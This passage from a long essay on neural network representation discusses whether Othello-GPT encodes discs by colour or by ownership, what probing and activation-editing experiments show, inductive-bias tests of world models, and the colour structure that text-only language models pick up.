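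Matching the models one pair at a time failed in 68 of 105 runs. None of the 105 runs failed when all the vision models were first combined into one structure and all the language models into another. Combining the models required no captioned photographs, because every vision model had processed the same images and every language model the same captions.

Yin and colleagues used the better maps to check why the earlier runs had failed. In 44 of 48 moderate failures, the better map also had the higher structural score, so the original search had missed it. But among the 17 runs that ended near chance, the better map scored higher in only two. In the other 15, searching harder for the best structural fit would not have led to the right answer.

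Results were worse still for medical scans and molecules, which were matched to their descriptions no better than chance even with the combined structures. Yin and colleagues also fitted maps using the true pairs. These maps ranked the correct description above about 85% of the others for scans and about 94% for molecules, where chance would be 50%. Yet they had lower structural scores than the chance-level maps, so choosing the best structural fit would have rejected a fairly accurate mapping.

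### What a successful match is evidence for

The successes show that symmetry is often less of a problem in practice than in theory. Once researchers have chosen two sets of items, a way of measuring similarity and a type of map, one mapping sometimes clearly fits best, and sometimes it is correct. Colours and broad classes of object can be irregular enough for this to happen.

Finer details are harder to match. In the successful runs of Yin and colleagues, about 1% of captions still ranked above the right one, equivalent to 400 in a collection of 40,000. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) argues that vision and language models share coarse meanings without sharing representations. Given a photograph of a car, for example, a vision model may retrieve a car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same model of car in any pose. *Persistent Representational Misalignment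 Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, and that larger models won't fix this because the cause lies in the data.

None of these experiments shows that a match in structure gives the vectors their content. Kawakita and colleagues could call 91.4% of the colour pairings correct only because they knew which colour each rating was about, having shown people those colours and given GPT-4 their codes. If the best structural fit determined content, the best-fitting pairing would be correct by definition, and the vector for one patient's scan could represent whatever some unrelated caption described. Cummins could accept that result and say that the scan was only the vector's intended target, since on his view the target depends on more than structure.

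Two systems can also represent the same things without having matching structures. People with and without red-green colour blindness judged the same 93 colours, but the colour-blind group saw different similarities among them. The blind search paired only 7.5% of the colours correctly between the two groups.

There is also a causal explanation for why models match at all. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that models trained separately on two kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data depict one world and the inputs that training treats as alike are related to states of that world in the same way. On this account, images and captions lead to similar structures because the same things cause both. Someone who thinks that causes fix content would therefore expect blind matching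 to succeed in such cases, as would someone who thinks that structure does.

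## Black and white discs, or mine and yours

Comparing whole structures can't distinguish between two descriptions of the same board that carry the same information. Researchers studying Othello-GPT have tried to use format to choose between two such descriptions, one giving each disc's colour and the other its owner. They ask which one a simple probe can read and which one the later layers use.

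### Probing for colour

Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each square by colour, as black, white or empty. Their linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. More flexible probes, each with a hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The flexible probes still got about a quarter of squares wrong on a network with random weights, so their accuracy on the trained network didn't come just from computing the board from traces of the moves.

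An accuracy near 80% sounds respectable for the linear probes, but most of it comes from empty squares. On average about 47% of squares are empty, and a weighted sum can detect which ones from the tokens played so far. A probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of every disc would be right about

0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 74%

of the time. The linear probes had therefore learned little about colour, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear.

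They then used the flexible probes for the editing test described earlier, which changes one square at a time. They repeated each edit at several layers, because later layers also draw on information that the first edit didn't change. In one example, when they edited only one layer, the next layer restored the original disc.

To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the new board and took the same number of the network's top predictions. Each illegal move among those predictions counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from them. Over 1,000 positions from legal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, both scored against the new board. In another 1,000 tests, on boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have memorized the right moves for those boards, since nothing in its training matched them.

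### Changing the labels

The case for a nonlinear code weakened when Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, looked at single neurons. One neuron in a middle layer seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on the next square diagonally, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves it responded to the same pattern with the colours swapped.

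Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, so from the mover's point of view, the first disc is yours and the second is mine in both patterns. The neuron's weights also favoured positions where the square just before those two was empty. Together, these conditions make the empty square a legal move.

Nanda then trained one linear colour probe on odd-numbered moves and another on even-numbered moves. Both were almost perfect in the middle of the game, but they pointed in nearly opposite directions, so the direction that meant "black" on odd moves meant "white" on even ones. When a single linear colour probe is trained on all the moves, the two directions cancel out.

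In the later paper, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on all moves but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". They also repeated the editing test. Their edit added a fixed vector d to the activations x at every layer,

x′ = x + αd,

where d is the probe's direction for, say, "mine on D4" and α sets the strength of the edit.

| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy | Errors after editing with it |
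|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% | Not reported |
| Black, white, empty | Flexible | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% | 0.10 |

With no edit, the average was 2.72 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* trained a separate network of the same size and found almost the same gap between linear probes, which were 75.8% accurate for colour and 99.5% accurate for ownership.

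The small difference between 0.12 and 0.10 does not show which description is right, because both methods left the turn unchanged and so changed the disc's colour and its owner together. The evidence favours ownership because the same vector works for both players. Adding "mine on D4" makes the network treat D4 as black when Black is about to move and as white when White is. Someone who wanted D4 to be black would have to reverse the vector whenever the turn changed.

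### Why only one description has to be easy to read

The earlier formula m = t × c connects a disc's owner (m), the turn (t) and the disc's colour (c), so any two of them determine the third.

| Turn, t | Owner, m | Colour, c = t × m |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Mine (+1) | Black (+1) |
| Black (+1) | Yours (−1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Mine (+1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Yours (−1) | Black (+1) |

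Suppose a network holds m and t along two separate directions, and a linear probe tries to read colour from them. It computes a × m + b × t + k, for some fixed numbers a, b and k, and answers "black" when the result is positive. To get both black rows right, it needs

a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0.

Adding these gives k > 0. To get both white rows right, it needs

−a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0,

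and adding these gives k < 0. No choice of numbers satisfies all four conditions, so a linear probe can't read colour from ownership and turn, even though together they determine it.

A flexible probe can do it easily. Its hidden units can compute max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and

c = max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) − 1

gives the right colour in all four rows. It also gives 0 for an empty square, where m is 0. Two hidden units per square are therefore enough to turn ownership into colour. Nanda suspects that the flexible probes of Li and colleagues did something like this. If so, their high accuracy on colour is what we would expect even from a network that never works out a disc's colour.

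We can't explain away the ownership result the same way, because a linear probe can't multiply colour by turn. If such a probe can recover ownership from the activations, the network must already have done the equivalent of that multiplication.

A network could, mathematically, represent colour, ownership and turn along three separate directions, and linear probes could then read all three. The 75% score for colour is evidence that Othello-GPT doesn't do this. It also doesn't seem to keep a second copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a linear probe on layer 5 read the board with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations, a new probe trained on what was left scored 33%, no better than guessing among three states.

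Each time the turn passes to the other player, every disc that the last move didn't flip changes from mine to yours or the reverse. Somebody updating a real board would find this a nuisance, but a transformer works out the board separately at each point in the game from the moves up to then, so it has no old labels to change.

### What happens when a player passes

Nanda and colleagues inferred whose turn it was from the move number, so their label "mine" can be wrong after a forced pass. Let s be +1 at odd-numbered moves and −1 at even-numbered ones. They labelled each disc s × c, which equals its true ownership, t × c, only while s and t agree.

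Suppose White plays move 40, Black has no legal move, and White plays move 41 as well. When the network predicts move 41, s is +1 because the number is odd, but t is −1 because White is moving. A black disc is therefore "mine" if labelled by move number but "yours" if labelled by the player about to move. The two methods give every disc opposite labels until another pass makes s and t equal again.

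A network could track a disc's colour, whether it belongs to the player whose turn it actually is, or a quantity that depends only on colour and move number. The last two are identical in any game without passes. Passes are uncommon and come mostly near the end, so a probe could score 99% overall with either set of labels.

The network does adjust to passes somehow. Garg found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of positions after a pass. If the network used move number alone, it would predict a move for Black at move 41, when Black has no legal move.

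This shows that the predictions depend on whose turn it really is, but not that the board directions do. The network might label discs by move number in its middle layers and correct for the pass later. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from moves that would be legal only for the other player. That also requires some information about whose turn it is, but in most games the move number would provide it.

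Someone could settle the question by training two linear probes, one on each set of labels, and comparing them only on positions after a single pass. Nanda and colleagues' probes became less accurate near the end of the game, which hints at a possible result. If the network follows the real mover, labels based on move number would make correct activations look wrong after a pass. That could explain part of the drop, though Nanda and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as the network not needing the whole board that late in the game.

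Descriptions of the network's input also differ. Nanda lists a token for passing, while Li and colleagues describe only the 60 tokens for squares, and Garg says the input does not mark passes. If a token appeared at every pass, counting tokens would always show whose turn it is, and this test would be impossible.

### How the network works out ownership

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Nanda and colleagues found heads that read from every other move, switching between the odd-numbered and even-numbered moves each turn. Some always read the moves of the player about to move, and others read the opponent's. A head that followed Black's moves would keep reading odd-numbered moves throughout the game.

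*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* classified all the heads in its 8-layer network and found that heads attending to either "my" moves or "their" moves made up nearly all of layers 3 and 4, but only about a fifth of layer 7. This suggests that the network sorts moves by player while working out the board, rather than building a coloured board first and relabelling it at the end. But players alternate turns unless one passes, so the heads could be sorting moves by odd and even move numbers instead, and only games with passes could distinguish the two.

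In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin directly changed whose turn it was. Baldwin trained a similar network on 5 million random games, then trained linear probes to read which colour would move next. The probes were more than 99% accurate, and the directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" were almost exactly opposite.

Adding one of these directions after layer 1 switched the predictions to the other player's moves. In one example, nearly all the predicted moves were right for the new player, but two illegal moves got equally high probabilities. The board probes showed that this happened because, over the next few layers, the network rebuilt the board with "mine" and "yours" swapped on most squares but not all.

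The edit left the moves in the record unchanged, so every disc kept its true colour. If the network worked out colours from the record and then multiplied them by the turn, the edit should have swapped every disc's owner. The incomplete swap fits better with a network that uses the turn while working out who owns each disc. This evidence isn't decisive, because adding a large vector to the activations can also disturb other things. The edits also worked badly in the first few moves of a game.

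Another of Baldwin's experiments tests whether later layers need anything besides ownership. Baldwin chose a board from a different game, described its squares only as mine, yours or empty, and calculated activations that the probe would read as that board. When Baldwin replaced all 512 numbers at the current move in a middle layer with these activations, the network still gave much more probability to legal moves on the new board than to illegal ones. Across about 28,000 tests, layers 4 and 5 gave the best results.

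The replacement removed any information about colour and turn from the activations at that move, yet the later layers could still find legal moves. They could have recovered some information about the turn from earlier moves, whose activations Baldwin did not change. Even so, this result is the best evidence that those layers work from ownership.

Editing ownership can have little effect on a network's moves even where probes read it accurately. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* also trained a network with a single layer. Linear probes could read ownership from it about 91% of the time, but editing the ownership directions had little effect on its moves. In the 8-layer network, probes were most accurate in the last two layers, but edits there had no clear effect either, probably because the network had already used the board information by then.

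### Splitting squares from owners

An ordinary linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Nothing in it connects "mine on C4" with "mine on D4". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for such a connection.

Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state (mine, yours or empty). It also learns a way to turn the network's activations into a grid of numbers, B. Its score for state q on square s is

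score(s, q) = rₛᵀ B f_q,

which means multiplying the grid by the square's vector on one side and the state's vector on the other. The state with the highest score is the probe's answer. The three state vectors are the same for every square.

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the probe read the board with 99% accuracy. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe was only 85% accurate when a general-purpose method compressed it to about the same size. One direction among the state vectors separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated mine from yours. Lee and colleagues used the probe to make edits that changed the predicted moves with almost no errors, even when they edited several squares at once.

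So the difference between mine and yours can take the same form all over the board, which makes ownership a simpler description than 64 unrelated distinctions. This doesn't independently test ownership against colour, though, because Lee and colleagues trained the probe on ownership labels derived from the move number, as Nanda and colleagues had.

The vectors for squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the match with the layout was much weaker. But they don't claim that the network separates squares from owners in this form. We would still need evidence that the network uses the similarities between squares before treating the layout as something it represents.

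### How much the moves already give away

Garg asks how much a probe's score shows when a simple summary of the moves would predict many of the same answers. The method compares each probe with two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a model can reach from a summary of the input chosen in advance. The ceiling is the accuracy possible from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

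U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe scores 0 if it does only as well as the summary, 1 if it is perfect, and below 0 if it does worse.

For Othello, the summary is the digest described earlier, which ignores flips, so anything above the floor must come from tracking them. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. Garg took eight positions from each of 1,000 random games and tested both sets of labels on the original network.

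| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 80% | 74% | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Flexible | 80% | 89% | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 81% | 99% | 0.92 |

The floor in this table is the best score from several models, some of them nonlinear, which puts the linear colour probe at a disadvantage. Garg therefore repeated the comparison with linear models only. Given just the digest, they identified colour 76.8% of the time and ownership 80.8% of the time. Adding the network's activations left the colour score almost unchanged at 76.7% but raised the ownership score to 98.9%. The activations therefore help a linear model identify who owns the flipped discs, but not their colour.

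The 0.45 for flexible colour probes understates the colour information in the network, because Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. With far more training data, Nanda and colleagues got 98.7% from flexible colour probes, which would give a share above 0.9 against the same floor. A probe needs more examples to learn to extract colour than to extract ownership, for which 4,700 positions were enough.

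The numbers also depend on the choice of summary. A summary with only the move number and the square's position gives a floor of 62%, and even the linear colour probe recovers a third of the headroom. A summary that roughly estimated flips would raise the floor and make every probe look worse. Ownership does better than colour with all three summaries that Garg tried.

### What the four views make of this

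These experiments shouldn't change much for someone who thinks structure alone fixes content. Colour and ownership are recodings of each other, so the activations match both. A defender of this view could say that only relations preserved by weighted sums count, which would favour ownership. But that restriction needs a reason, and the obvious one is that later layers take weighted sums of the activations, which makes the argument depend on how the network uses the activations as well as on their structure.

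Information doesn't distinguish colour from ownership either, unless we also consider how easily a later process could extract it. Harding's version of the view includes ease of extraction, and if only linear probes count, these results favour ownership. A purely causal theory could favour colour instead. If the program that generated the games stored its discs as black and white, colour would be closer to the source of the data than ownership.

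The view based on use and training gives the clearest answer, that the network represents discs as mine and yours, and the evidence supports it well. One rule about ownership identifies legal moves for both players, and Nanda's neuron responds to a pattern of ownership whichever colours make it up. The edits and Baldwin's replaced boards show that later layers use ownership to choose moves. We could also describe the neuron as responding to one colour pattern on Black's turn and the opposite pattern on White's, but that description needs two conditions for a single response.

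This makes "mine" and "yours" the better labels for the directions that the linear probes found, but the network can still have information about colour.

Egan could accept both labels as glosses for different purposes. Ownership helps to explain how the network finds legal moves, while colour is more useful for drawing the board for a spectator. But it would be wrong to gloss the network as storing colours along fixed directions. Bergman's view would allow both contents if both met the conditions for representation, though the case for colour is weaker when we ask what later layers use.

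As long as we keep track of whose turn it really is, we expect the same moves whether we describe discs by colour or by owner, so this indeterminacy is harmless. It could matter whether we work out ownership from the real mover or from the move number. After Black passes, these two methods give every disc opposite owners, and anyone who edits the board using the wrong method will give discs to the wrong player.

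## The whole board, or only the legal moves

Colour and ownership are two ways to describe the same board. The legal next moves give less information about it, since many boards share the same ones, but they are all that Othello-GPT needs to get right in training.

Vafa and colleagues tested several kinds of network and concluded that they tend to represent the legal moves rather than the whole board. Studies of Othello-GPT's internal workings partly contradict this.

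### A marker on a line

Vafa and colleagues also study a simpler case, in which a marker moves along a row of five positions. It starts at position 1. Each token moves it one step left, moves it one step right or leaves it where it is, and it can't move off either end.

| Position | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stay, right |
| 2, 3 or 4 | Left, stay, right |
| 5 | Left, stay |

A network could predict the legal tokens perfectly by sorting sequences into "left end", "middle" and "right end". But these three labels aren't enough to update the prediction after each step. When a marker in the middle moves right, it reaches the end if it was at position 4 and stays in the middle otherwise, so some part of the network has to track the marker's exact position.

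A transformer can redo the count for every prediction because it has the whole record of moves. Its early layers might distinguish all five positions while its last layers distinguish only three.

Positions 3 and 4 allow the same next tokens, but moving right twice is legal only from position 3. This suggests that a network could represent all the move sequences that could legally follow, a target between the legal next moves and the full state. In Othello, these sequences give nearly as much detail as the board, but they don't distinguish between finished boards, which allow no further moves.

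### Teaching a network random labels

The method that Vafa and colleagues use is the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way and not another when the examples allow both. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one doesn't read anything from the activations. It tests how a network generalises when it learns a new task:

1. Give every board a label, 0 or 1, at random.
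2. Train the network further on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Collect the labels that the network then gives to other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

No answer for an unseen board is right or wrong, so accuracy isn't the point. What matters is which sequences the network treats alike. The probe has two measures, which compare pairs of sequences:

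treating the same board alike = P(same label | same board)

telling different boards apart = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that gave the same answer for every board would score perfectly on the first measure without distinguishing any boards. Neither measure depends on whether we describe discs by colour or by owner.

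They used a version of this method on a transformer trained to predict the orbits of simulated planets. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it to output the force on each planet, and its answers fit a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force didn't depend on distance.

For Othello, they compared a transformer already trained to predict moves with an identical one that had no such training.

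| Transformer | Treating the same board alike | Telling different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict moves did not change the first score but lowered the second. In the four other types of network tested, it raised the first and lowered the second. Training on Othello therefore made all five types more likely to treat different boards alike.

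To see whether legal moves explained which boards the networks merged, Vafa and colleagues split pairs of different boards by whether both boards allowed the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at telling boards apart when the moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. Every type of network scored higher when the moves differed, both in Othello and on the five-position line.

They also trained networks to output the whole board. Even when the output had discs in the wrong places, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This result comes from a figure about Mamba models, which process sequences differently from transformers.

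### How far these scores support the coarser target

A network that generalised only by legal moves would score close to 0 on boards with the same legal moves. The transformer's 0.458 is well above that, so its generalisations also depended on something else. The gap between 0.458 and 0.625 shows that the transformer was worse at telling boards apart when they shared legal moves, but the legal moves themselves may not be the reason. Such boards probably also have more discs in common, and a network that represented whole boards might confuse similar ones too.

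The choice of positions makes this more likely. Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings, all consisting of the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network couldn't do well just by noticing which squares players had used. This sensible precaution limits the test to closely related positions from early in the game, and it may not remove every shortcut. The 2,100 positions include shorter stretches of those openings, which even an untrained network could tell apart by length.

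The scores also depend on how many labelled examples the network gets, so the probe measures a tendency that changes as the network learns. With 10 examples, the trained transformer scored only 0.363 at telling boards apart and 0.862 at treating the same board alike. With 500, the first score rose to 0.853 and the second fell to 0.578.

Many single errors on a board leave the legal moves unchanged, as erasing C4 did in the earlier example, so we would expect some wrong boards to have the right legal moves even if the errors were random. The rebuilt boards are evidence for the coarser target only if this happens more often than it would with the same number of errors placed randomly.

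The same paper contains evidence for the finer target, the whole board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three tasks that depend on the discs, such as tracking which colour has more of them. A list of legal moves isn't enough to do these tasks. The transformer already trained on Othello moves reached 96% accuracy on the majority task, compared with 75% for the one without that training. It also did better on the other two tasks, so learning to predict moves had given it something useful for counting discs.

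These findings are compatible if the network computes the board in its middle layers and converts it into legal moves near the end. With few examples of a new task, the network might rely on the legal moves, which would be easiest to read from the last layer. With more examples, training could recover information about the discs. The inductive bias probe can't confirm this because it changes the network's weights and doesn't measure what information the activations contained beforehand.

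### Championship games and random games

We can also test for the coarser target without altering the network, by looking more than one move ahead. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a version of Connect Four to show why one move is not enough. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and nobody wins early. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that always gives every column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

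The tests compare the continuations a network accepts after two records of play. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it more than some small probability. If both records lead to the same board, the network should accept the same continuations after each. If they lead to different boards, it should accept some continuations after one record that it rejects after the other, and these should be the continuations that are legal from the one board but not the other.

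They applied these tests to the championship and random-game networks of Li and colleagues. The random-game network did well and the championship network did badly, although the two look similar if we check only whether their next moves are legal or whether a probe can read the board. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, the championship network accepted different continuations.

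The difference also showed when the researchers replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

The championship network was trained on far fewer games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* counts 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 synthetic ones, about 180 times as many. But the variety of the data seems to matter as well as the quantity. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on routes through Manhattan. A network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes found 20% of the continuations that distinguish one state from another. One trained on 31 million slightly varied routes found 24%, and one trained on 91 million random walks found essentially all of them. Ten times as much data made little difference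 while the routes were still efficient.

These results count against the idea that the random-game network treats all boards with the same next moves as identical, because its later predictions depend on differences that the next moves don't reveal. But the results don't show that the network represents the board internally. The 2024 paper also proves that any network whose next-move predictions are always exactly right will recover every legal continuation. A large enough collection of unrelated shortcuts would therefore pass the test as easily as a network that tracked the discs.

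### Legal moves that come before the board

Nanda and colleagues studied how Othello-GPT arrives at its predictions by comparing when the board and the legal moves appear in its layers. They expected the network to compute the board first and use it to find the moves. For each position, they found the earliest layer from which their linear probes could read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final output step to every layer and found the earliest one whose top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

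From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. In some late positions, the probes did not read the whole board correctly at any layer.

A network doesn't need every disc to find the legal moves, so requiring all 64 squares to be right might seem too strict. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried requiring the probes to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make each legal move playable. Legal moves still came first in many late positions.

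A likely reason is that late positions are easier, since few squares remain empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network might combine "this square is empty" with a simple clue, such as whether the mover's discs surround it. Mislabelled discs after a pass could explain some of the late failures to read the board, but passes are probably too rare to explain a pattern that begins at move 30.

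The network still uses the board at that point. When Nanda and colleagues edited discs in positions after move 30, the predictions followed the new board with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They propose that the network has more than one way to find legal moves. It might make a quick estimate in its early layers and correct it later using the board.

If so, whether the network represents the whole board or only the legal moves depends on the stage of the game and the layer. Late in a game, an early layer can encode the correct legal moves before the network has computed a complete board. That layer is the best candidate for a part of the network that represents legal moves without deriving them from the whole board.

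### What the heuristics are about

The "bag of heuristics" account of Othello-GPT describes many local rules and no single procedure for playing out the game, but some of these rules are about discs, so the account does not clearly favour the coarser target. For example, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a layer 1 neuron that earlier researchers found. Roughly, if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

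This rule is often right, because a disc on A4 may have trapped the discs next to it. But if A4 was legal only because of a line in another direction, and D4 is empty, then nothing in row 4 flips, and B4 and C4 may still belong to the player about to move. The network needs other rules to correct the mistake.

The network can build a board out of unreliable rules. A transformer with 8 layers can't play through 60 moves one after another, but applying many rules in parallel is a plausible substitute. This claim about how the network computes the board is compatible with its activations representing the board. Rules that go straight from the record of moves to a legal move, without tracking any discs, would be much stronger evidence for the coarser target, the legal moves alone.

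The 2025 neuron study looked for rules automatically by training a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict each neuron's activity. The questions could cover whether each square was mine, yours or empty, which move came last, and which discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule might be "C3 is empty, D4 is yours and E5 is mine", which makes C3 a legal move.

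When the researchers replaced these neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still chose legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply, especially when the neurons were in layers 5 and 6.

They also tested individual patterns. For each playable square, they chose two patterns of three squares, either of which would make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons for one of them. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.031 where only the other pattern did. But the network's overall accuracy barely changed, from almost 100% to 99.4%, so the network must have other ways to find the same moves.

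These neurons link the board to the legal moves. They take in information about who owns particular discs, and their output makes a particular move more likely. We can reasonably say that an individual rule neuron represents "C3 is legal along this diagonal", which is more specific than "C3 is legal" because C3 can be legal along other lines too.

The trees can't show that the network works only in terms of discs, because their only inputs were discs and recent moves. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit any short rule, and some of these may take part in computations spread across many neurons, which this method would miss.

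### Information that the legal moves leave out

If Othello-GPT represented only the legal next moves, its activations wouldn't show why a square is illegal. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish three types of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. They took positions from 800 random games, replaced the next move with an illegal one, and read the activations just after it.

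At layer 5, a probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that also classified the type of violation was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. It was worst at identifying moves on occupied squares, although the rule against them is the simplest. These probes classify the move just played, so they don't decode which moves are legal next.

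Cao and colleagues also compared pairs of legal moves from the same position, where one move flipped a particular disc and the other did not. Across 1,000 such pairs, their board probe gave very different readings for that disc after the two moves. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that linear probes can read which discs the last move flipped, and that the network uses this information. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction from the activations, the predictions moved towards those for a board on which the disc hadn't flipped, with an average of 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the edit.

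Most of this evidence shows only that the information is present, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests of whether the networks use it to later work. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks to predict chess moves and used linear probes to read the board from their last layers. For each network, they compared the change in activations that would improve the probe's reading with the change that would improve the predicted move. The two directions were almost perpendicular, as we would expect if the probe and the move prediction relied on separate information.

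In another test, an opponent chose moves that would make the probe misread the board. This sometimes led the networks to play illegal moves, but often not because of a misread board. In one network trained on 10 million random games, 86% of these illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read, so the network played them even though the information needed to reject them was available.

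This doesn't directly apply to Othello-GPT. Balogh and Jelasity studied only the last layer, where a network may have finished using the board. Edits to Othello-GPT's last layers also have little effect, while edits to its middle layers change its moves.

### An edit that matters only later

The edits described so far mostly changed discs that immediately affected the legal moves, so they don't show whether the network also represents discs that don't affect them yet. A better test would change a disc in a way that leaves the current legal moves the same but alters later ones.

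One position that would work comes from the opening C4, C5, F6, which leaves black discs on C4, D4, E4, E5 and F6 and white discs on C5 and D5. It is White's turn, so changing the disc on F6 from "yours" to "mine" makes it white.

| | True board | Board with F6 changed to white |
|---|---|---|
| White's legal moves now | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3, F5 | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3, F5 |
| Black's legal moves after White plays F5 | B6, C6, D6, E6, F4, G6 | B6, C6, D6, E6, G6, G7 |

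C3 was already legal, and the white disc on F6 only makes it legal along a second line. The legal moves on the two boards differ after White plays F5. On the true board, Black can play F4, trapping F5 between F4 and F6. On the edited board, Black can't play F4 but can play G7.

A researcher would edit the middle layers after Black plays F6 and check that the predictions for White stay the same. They would then add F5 to the record, without repeating the edit, and see whether the network now predicts G7 instead of F4. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the network had stored the owner of F6 before it affected which moves were legal, and used that information later. A list of White's legal moves couldn't have carried the information, because the edit didn't change the list.

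The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because when F5 enters the record, the network can work out the board again from the moves and ignore what it computed earlier. It might build a complete board every time and never reuse one. Repeating the edit after F5 would avoid this problem, but the test would then be an ordinary edit to a disc that already affects the legal moves.

One of Baldwin's experiments comes close to the first half of this test. Baldwin changed a disc on A1 from white to black in a position where this shouldn't have affected the legal moves. But the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit also changed the network's reading of B2. As a result, the network gave too little probability to B4, which was still legal. Baldwin looked only at the next move, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change to A1 would have mattered later. Because an edit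 can affect other squares, anyone running the full test would need to check the probe's reading of every other square before drawing conclusions from the moves.

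## Language models: the world, or text about the world

A language model is trained only on text, not on the world that the text describes, just as Othello-GPT is trained only on records of moves, not on the board. Patterns in text correlate with facts about the world. For example, people probably mention Oslo more often with Bergen than with Lima, which is much farther away. A model's activations may therefore match the world only as a side effect of matching the text, as in Williams's example of colour words.

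The match with the world can come free with the match with text. Suppose f maps the model's vehicles to words, so that a relation V among vehicles matches a relation T among words, such as "appears in similar sentences to". Suppose g maps words to the things they name, so that T matches a relation H among those things. Then

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ T(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) ↔ H(g(f(vᵢ)), g(f(vⱼ))).

The vehicles now match the things too, even if the model makes no use of that match.

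### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They used a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples to locate each name in CIELAB, a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look. For 18 common names, they ranked all the pairs by similarity, once in the colour space and once in a model's activations. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

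BERT's best layer scored 0.26 with its activations averaged over random sentences containing each colour name. But much simpler methods came close. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, scored 0.23. A table of how strongly each colour name is associated with the words up to three places away scored 0.17.

They also fitted linear maps from the vectors to the colour space, and subtracted the score the same method got with shuffled colours. BERT reached 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, against 0.72 for fastText and 0.70 to 0.72 for the association tables. Word associations alone therefore provide most of the match with colour.

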